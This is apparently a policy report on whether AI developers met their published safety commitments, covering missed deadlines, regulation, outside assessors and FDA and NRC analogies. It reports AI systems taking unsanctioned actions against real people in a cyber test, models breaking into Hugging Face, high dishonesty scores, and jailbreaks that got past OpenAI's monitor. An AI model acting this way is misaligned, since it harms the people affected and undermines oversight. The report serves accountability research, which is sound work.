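| Anthropic: ASL-3 security against insiders | 22 May 2025 | Changed on 14 May 2025 | A minor revision |

### Frameworks and tests that missed their date

The Seoul commitments also allow a rate to be calculated, because sixteen companies made the same promise with the same deadline. The Midas Project (2025) reported on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component. By that count, six of the sixteen (38%) were on time.

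The group applied a strict standard. Its ten failures included Meta, which had published a framework that month, and xAI, which had published a draft. More companies pass if the test is only whether they have a framework. By METR's December 2025 count, at most twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) had one ten months after the deadline. The count also depends on what qualifies as a framework, since Future of Life Institute (2025) credits the Chinese company Zhipu with one and METR does not.

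xAI missed a date of its own as well. In its draft of 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version "within three months". Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that the company had missed the deadline and not acknowledged it. The xAI (2025) framework that finally replaced the draft is dated 20 August.

xAI's final framework came 102 days after the three months it had promised ran out. A second draft, dated 20 February, repeated the promise (xAI, 2025), and the framework was 92 days late counting from that draft. Gallagher counts from the Seoul deadline and puts the delay at six months. The delay mattered because xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, when the final framework was overdue and the company had only a draft written for models "not currently in development".

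Anthropic's lapses in 2024 were much smaller, and the public knows of them because Anthropic reviewed its own first year under its policy. It reported four:

- It completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It replaced the specified test tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
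- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to show the required safety margin before the next threshold.

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk and said the three extra days had produced better evaluations. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months. In three of the four cases, its remedy included changing the policy's text. That may have been sensible, since rushed tests are less useful, but it also means a company can improve its compliance record by loosening its own requirements.

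The last case in this group concerns oversight of Anthropic. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites a TIME report that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its website listed only four directors. Anthropic did not answer a question about this before the article appeared.

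### Was the safeguard due at all?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, shows how hard it is to prove that a safeguard was missing. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. That rating calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse.

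The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

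In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. But it argued that the standard didn't apply. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

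OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but the defence has two weaknesses. It published the clarification in the same document that announced the model, when the narrower reading was already convenient. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

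The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework but gave no date. Nearly seven months later, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

By then, critics had asked whether the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had already reached the Critical level, at which the framework would have required OpenAI to halt development. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" they had. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating and called the incident unprecedented.

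xAI's case involves less interpretation, because the company had published a number. In its August 2025 framework, xAI made it a criterion for deployment that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, the honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

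The passage that sets the limit contains no exception for coding models, although the framework's introduction describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize". Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger in a model that acts on a user's computer than in one that only chats, which seems right. xAI's next contested model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed xAI as one of two companies that had "substantially implemented" their frameworks, but it based that rating on xAI's own survey answers.

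Google's disputed case concerns whether an update needed new evaluations. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. Google later added that it had run further safety tests.

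A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, users had access to it for seven days while Google cited an evaluation of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it, and Google may have tested the model adequately without publishing the results.

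### Promises that changed before they fell due

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It reached ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 without having fully defined ASL-4. Obsolete reported this the same day, and Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

Anthropic is right that it changed the promise seven months before it was due. It also argued that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching that level, and those were still absent. The promise was about half met under the 2023 text, although nothing was due under the text in force in May 2025.

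Obsolete first suggested that Anthropic had made the change quietly, but later clarified that a marked-up copy on Anthropic's website discussed it. Anthropic also disputed that it could rewrite its policy at will, because the board must approve changes after consulting the trust. That process makes a careless change less likely, but it doesn't help an outsider who relied on the old wording and never read the marked-up copy.

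Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements eight days before it activated the standard. The earlier text had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new text extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders more broadly, which Anthropic called "a minor revision". This is the clearest case of a company narrowing a required safeguard just before having to meet it, though no public evidence shows whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier version.

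OpenAI changed a release rule in 2025 as well. In February, it wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that it could deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or below after mitigation. In April, it replaced this rule with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk. The two rules might lead to the same decisions, but the old one required OpenAI to assign a named level to the remaining risk.

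In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Several of the seven reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so their judgments deserve some caution. The finding is correct at least for Anthropic, whose February policy dropped the general promise to hold models back.

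### Safeguards that arrived on time

Companies have also kept a fair number of promises. OpenAI said in its February 2025 update that it planned to publish a revised Preparedness Framework "later this year", and it did so in April. It also kept its promise to publish a system card for its deep research agent before expanding access, although the agent's first subscribers had waited three weeks for the card.

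Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections running on the day it released Claude Opus 4. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Even GPT-5.3-Codex launched with most of its protections against malicious users in place. These included a two-stage monitor that could block dangerous answers, penalties for repeat offenders and a programme for verified security professionals. OpenAI also delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale, according to Fortune (2026).

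OpenAI delivered the monitor on time, but it had gaps that a record of launch dates would not show. Hired attackers found six complete universal jailbreaks against its second stage in 1,375 hours of testing. OpenAI decided that these were "not blocking" for the launch because other protections remained, and said it would fix them. In a separate exercise, attackers submitted 279 examples that they thought the monitor should have stopped, and experts confirmed 132 of them. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

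### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure whether companies keep their promises. It scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments, which the White House secured from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

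The researchers avoided relying on scandals by starting from the text of the eight commitments. They broke it into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release, and checked every company against each one. A company scored one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

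Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think the larger reason is that its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which is the closest of the study's measures to a release condition. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none received full marks. The published versions of the study give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the breakdown by company.

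These scores reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some points were also easy to earn. Companies that make no audio or images received full marks for labelling AI-generated media, and Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

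The study also cannot show how often safeguards were late. The companies promised to begin immediately, but the commitments set no dates for particular measures. A company that introduced a protection in 2023 would receive the same point as one that introduced it in December 2024.

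## What can regulators and outside reviewers check today?

A regulator with legal powers could probably find out whether a company's misuse classifier was running on the day it released a model, but no law specifically requires anyone to check. US state laws and European Union rules mostly require companies to describe their safeguards truthfully. Outside reviewers saw much more of the inner workings of Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 than in earlier years, but they mainly studied how models behave and how the companies monitor them internally. Few of their findings concern the safeguards on a product at launch.

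### What the laws require

| Rules | In force | Due by release | Continuing duties | Incident reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Published framework and transparency report | Yearly review of the framework; summaries of risk from internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published framework | Registration with the state | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
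| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Model report to the regulator | New risk assessment at least every six months, with exceptions | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies subject to both the Californian and the European rules, quotes the statute as requiring a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" subjects including capability thresholds, mitigations, and a review of whether the mitigations are adequate before the company deploys a model. The law therefore requires a company to have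 a procedure for deciding on release, but it doesn't set the standard that a model must meet.

By the day of release, the company must also publish a transparency report on the model. The report must include any general restrictions on the model's use and a summary of what the company did to follow its framework for that model. The first item roughly corresponds to use restrictions and the second to release conditions, although the statute doesn't use those terms. Because a summary is enough, the company doesn't have to name a classifier that release depended on or say when that classifier started working.

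### When a false statement is punishable

SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about whether it has followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, even if the company is truthful about it.

How much this helps depends on how the company wrote its framework. Suppose a company promises to run a biology classifier on every model above a certain threshold, and writes in its system card that the classifier is active. If its logs show that the classifier was off on launch day, California's attorney general could bring a case over both the broken promise and the false statement. But if the company promised only to "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework, the missing classifier would not by itself prove a breach,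 because the company could argue that its other safeguards were enough.

The fines are small for companies of this size. At the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the percentage falls as revenue grows. A public finding that a company had lied about its safeguards would probably cost it more than the fine.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is the best-documented test of the law so far, and it has apparently led to no public finding. The dispute was about what OpenAI's framework meant. OpenAI had described its monitoring in the system card, so nobody had to establish whether a safeguard was working.

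Incident-reporting deadlines don't fill this gap. A critical safety incident under SB 53 generally involves death, injury or another catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such harm more likely. If a classifier was off for a week and nobody took advantage of the outage, the company normally wouldn't have to report it.

### Two sets of promises

Companies have also separated the documents they write for regulators from their better-known safety policies. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary and says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI made a similar division with its Frontier Governance Framework, and wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

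This may limit what a regulator can enforce. If the compliance document is the framework that SB 53 refers to, a company could break a promise in its voluntary policy without violating its legal one. A court might decide that both documents count. The ban on false statements also covers what a company says elsewhere about managing catastrophic risk. Still, the Midas Project's complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework, and a similar complaint about a newer model would first have to address whether that document counts.

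Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised Anthropic for being the first company to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy. He says the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both the framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility. A separate document is reasonable in principle, because the legal definitions of catastrophic risk differ from Anthropic's own. Calvin's objection is stronger for internal deployment, where the public has few other ways to check what a company does.

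### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this condition on release and moved closer to California's approach. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Its attorney general will be able to sue companies that make false statements or fail to submit required reports.

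New York's clearest improvement on California is its shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Officials may be able to act while an incident is still unfolding, but the deadline doesn't help them check a safeguard at launch unless something has gone wrong.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor could compare a system card with the company's deployment records, a check that California's law doesn't require anyone outside the company to make. But an annual audit could take place many months after a release, so the company would need to have kept logs showing which version of each classifier was running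 and when.

These state laws may not last in their present form. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. He doubted that passing it would be better than passing no bill.

### What the EU regulator receives

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with it. A company that doesn't sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

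Under the Code, a company may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, a general condition much like the one in Google DeepMind's framework. The Code doesn't specify which safeguards make a risk acceptable. METR's template includes a sample rule that a company must verify customers' identities before giving them the advanced cyber abilities of a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself. But METR points out that the Code prescribes neither that capability level nor the mitigations for it. METR also says it doesn't believe its template "reduces risks to acceptable levels", so a company could copy it and still have inadequate safeguards.

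The Code's main advantage is the model report that companies send to the European Commission's AI Office. In it, the company describes the safety mitigations it has implemented, their limitations, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It normally has to submit the report by the time of release, but can get up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are necessary for managing the risks.

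The AI Office can ask for further documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and fine a company that answers a request with misleading information. It is therefore better placed than the American states to establish whether a named safeguard was working at release. It would still need to ask for the logs, because testing a model later can't establish whether a filter was running at release.

The rules also require some outside testing. Companies that follow METR's template would give independent evaluators access to their most capable model versions, including versions with minimal safeguards. This access helps evaluators find out what a model can do, but they can't use a version with minimal safeguards to measure how well the finished product blocks misuse.

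### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). They agreed with it as their best guess, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

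Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards worked. If a model isn't capable enough to carry out catastrophic sabotage, the risk is low whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Limited capability will also stop being a reason for confidence as models improve.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had given them its internal version of the report, with examples it withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only the public report would believe.

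The researchers worked only from the internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They read Anthropic's description of its monitoring but didn't inspect the system, so they could not have confirmed that it was working on a particular day. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

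METR had also reviewed the previous Risk Report, from February, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR later issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. Outside review can therefore improve a company's published reasoning even when the reviewers cannot require changes. This correction came in May, about three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered by the section on automated research.

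### A classifier gap that lasted eleven months

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document. Because of the gap, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, but still rated that risk no higher than low.

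The gap appears to have been open during at least one major release. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 classifiers, which guard against these weapons, on 22 May 2025 and published the report on 14 August 2026. Any eleven-month period between those dates includes February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If the gap was in those classifiers, Anthropic released the model while part of a safeguard it considered active was not working as intended.

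The gap may have been narrow, and the classifiers may have blocked most dangerous requests throughout. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a failure that the public might never have discovered. But Anthropic would have been wrong about the safeguard without intending to mislead anyone. SB 53's good-faith exception would probably protect an honest but mistaken statement like that, so a law against lying can't replace testing the safeguard.

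### More access and more redactions

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would expand METR's access. Six METR staff would get company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

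METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such access can produce. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

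METR's conclusions were better informed than those of the October review, but readers could see less of the evidence. METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low.

Secrecy should be a smaller problem when outsiders check a named safeguard than when they check how much AI speeds up research. Evidence about research speed may reveal training methods that a competitor could copy, while a statement that a biology classifier was active from the first hour of a release would reveal very little. METR's current access might allow it to make such a check, but its November assessment was about the pace of research.

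### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Before 2026, outside testers usually examined a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, for example whether the company's monitors cover every use. A tester who receives only the model can't examine those controls.

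On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
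| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, placed at OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents |

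METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a second test of the company's monitors. This would come closest to testing a safeguard, because METR could look for bad behaviour that the monitors miss.

Apollo Research will publish two reports under its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement.

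Apollo faces a stricter rule: it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a classifier had been switched off at launch, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the logs before publishing that. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

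Transluce controls the content of its report and will say which requests for access OpenAI declined. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public.

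OpenAI also wants time to correct problems before the public learns about them, which is one of seven principles it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if a finding would help attackers, but the eventual report should still record when the fault began. Otherwise, readers might not learn that a safeguard that now works was broken at release.

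### Did OpenAI keep its promise of employee-like access?

The pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

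OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. Transluce has agreed in principle to a broader assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme, since nobody forced the company to start it, and considers the assessors credible. But he points out that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge, and he worries that the company is backing away from it. He thinks OpenAI may have met its separate commitments under the White House Accord.

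The four projects can't yet show which safeguards were working when GPT-6 Astra launched in September. OpenAI announced the projects more than two months after the launch and limited their first phase mainly to training and internal use. The projects could show whether some conditions on internal deployment worked, such as the monitoring OpenAI requires for its own staff. METR's first assessment covers only one training run, which might not have produced a model that customers use.

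### Independence without legal authority

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea in his September essay, writing that the evaluators would verify a company's "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Checking a named safeguard at release would fit that description.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI laboratory staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

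The point about authority is correct, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI grant access by agreement. Gyges's broader claim that METR is not meaningfully independent looks weaker after October, when METR published a review in which it called Anthropic's report far from adequate. But one critical review can't rule out that social ties affect which questions METR asks or how much benefit of the doubt it gives.

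OpenAI's assessors have different conflicts. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve the staff who take part. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its work to that of a contractor. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but the possibility of a future purchase could still affect its independence. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help.

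Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has also called for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. This review is narrower than METR's work because it doesn't assess whether the risk is acceptable. It could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report, but it could establish that a classifier was working only if Anthropic treated the classifier's operation as part of the procedure and gave the reviewer the relevant records. Anthropic commissions the review, so it has more influence over the choice of reviewer than a company would have over the choice of a government inspector.

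### Government testers in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it has no commercial reason to please a developer. But it depends on companies for early access because it has no legal power to demand a model before release.

The institute publishes findings that embarrass developers, and even itself. On 4 August, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by Anthropic, reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. In October, it published a second, independent report alongside Anthropic's.

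The cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off during that test. The results are evidence of what the model might do without those safeguards, and a reason to require them, but they can't show whether the safeguards on Fable 5 worked.

The institute's attempts to jailbreak models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and Fable 5 are more relevant. Testers need a version of the product with the safeguard switched on, so their attempts can show both that the safeguard was running and how hard it was to get around. These tests come closer than any other check available today to showing that a named safeguard was working at release.

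How much outside testing shows about a released model depends on which version the testers receive. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and the final launch candidates. A test of the launch candidate with its production safeguards would be strong evidence, provided the company changed nothing before launch. OpenAI also wrote that it includes assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides how much of this evidence appears there.

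## What public record would make the difference verifiable?

A public register with one entry per safeguard would let an outsider check most of these promises. Each entry would have to record the promise's original wording and date, the safeguard's state on release day, and the rule for changing the safeguard. No AI company or regulator keeps such a register, but two US agencies keep similar records in other industries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracks the studies that drug companies must still complete after it approves a drug. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates the tests a new reactor must pass before it loads fuel from the limits on running it afterwards.

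### What drug companies owe after approval

The FDA often approves a drug while some questions about it are still open, such as how safe it is for children. It can then impose a postmarketing requirement, a study that the company is legally obliged to carry out. A postmarketing commitment is a study that the company agrees to in writing without a legal duty. Both resemble AI companies' promises to do something by a set date, because the product can be sold before the study is finished.

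FDA gives each study a status: pending, ongoing, delayed, terminated, submitted, fulfilled or released. "Delayed" means behind the original schedule, even if FDA has since agreed that the company needs more time, so a company usually can't make a late study look on time by moving the deadline. "Released" means FDA has told the company in writing that it no longer has to do the study, so readers can tell a dropped commitment from a completed one.

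According to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, companies had 1,636 open requirements on 30 September 2024, and 489 of them (30%) were off schedule. FDA closed another 237 during the preceding year. Companies had fulfilled 156 of these, and FDA released them from the other 81 but replaced 19 of those with revised requirements.

The 30% figure probably overstates how often companies are late, because a finished study leaves the list of open requirements while a delayed one stays on it. On the same date, only 325 (16%) of the 2,091 requirements FDA had set since fiscal year 2018 were delayed, but many of the 2,091 were too recent to be late. Calculating a fair rate requires data on closed studies as well as open ones, but FDA's public database removes each study a year after it closes.

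The rule about original dates also has an exception for studies in children. When FDA extends the deadline for one, the new date counts as the original. Even so, these studies made up 252 of the 489 off-schedule requirements.

FDA took many years to make its records reliable. The inspector general of its parent department (HHS OIG) found in 2006 that the agency could not readily tell whether studies were progressing. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in *Drug Safety* (2015) that the data were still incomplete, late and inaccurate. By then FDA had also failed to publish its required annual reports for 2013 and 2014, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. HHS OIG's *FDA is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* recommended a standard electronic form so that staff would not have to type in data by hand. The office closed that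 recommendation as implemented only in March 2024.

Companies owed FDA 750 annual status reports in fiscal 2024, and FDA did not receive 101 of them (13%) that year. An AI register would have the same problem if nobody followed up on missing entries, so it should mark missing updates as missing rather than repeat the last known status.

### What Vogtle Unit 3 had to pass before loading fuel

Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, was the first US reactor to reach fuel loading under a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The NRC issued the licence on 10 February 2012 and published its appendices as separate documents. Appendix C lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the operator had to complete, each with acceptance criteria. Appendix A contains the technical specifications, which limit how the operator runs the plant.

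US law requires this separation. The NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022) explains that the licence must identify acceptance criteria that are "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant is safe to run as licensed. Before the plant operates, the NRC must find that it meets those criteria.

The operator, Southern Nuclear, finished documenting 398 items on 29 July 2022, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022). According to a public notice from the NRC (2022), its staff reviewed the operator's notifications, inspected some of the work themselves, and completed a verification form for each item. On 3 August, NRC official Gregory Bowman told the operator that the plant met all the criteria and that the items "no longer constitute regulatory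 requirements" (*Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met*, 2022). Under the licence, the technical specifications took effect with the same finding. Anyone can therefore look up the day when the limits on operating replaced the conditions for starting, and who signed the letter.

The NRC's *Combined License* for the plant also divides the start-up into steps.

| Step | What had to come first | What the operator could then do |
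|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading | Pre-operational tests and the NRC's finding | Load fuel and test the reactor before starting it |
| Low power | Successful tests with fuel loaded | Run at up to 5% of full power |
| Rising power | Successful low-power tests | Run at up to 100%, for testing only |
| Normal operation | Successful tests at rising power | Run at up to 3,400 megawatts of heat |

These steps resemble a limited release followed by a broad one, except that each step has written tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published no comparable test for ending the limited releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. But the NRC concentrated its own checking on the first step. After that, the operator evaluated its own results, notified the agency, and had to report any breach of the steps within 24 hours.

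The licence also covers standing safeguards, listing programmes that the operator had to start by a given milestone and then keep running, such as full fire protection before fuel loading. Two days before the NRC issued its *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* (2022), staff sent the commissioners a memo with a table showing the status of the programme inspections. They wrote that every programme due before fuel loading was either in place or "on track". That wording would be too loose for an AI release, because a classifier that isn't running yet doesn't block anything.

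Outsiders could follow the Vogtle unit's progress before the decision. In the summer of 2022, World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load* reported that only two criteria remained. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reported what remained for GPT-6 Astra that August, because OpenAI had published no list of unfinished work.

The structure of the nuclear record is worth copying for AI models, but its timetable is too slow. The NRC and the operator had ten years between the licence and the finding, while AI companies release new models every few months. A pressure test on a pipe also stays informative for longer than a jailbreak test, which a new technique can suddenly make obsolete.

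### What the existing AI trackers record

Several organisations already collect some of the information a register would need. METR's policy comparison is the best public source for exact wording because it names the version of each framework it quotes, but it doesn't track what happened at each release.

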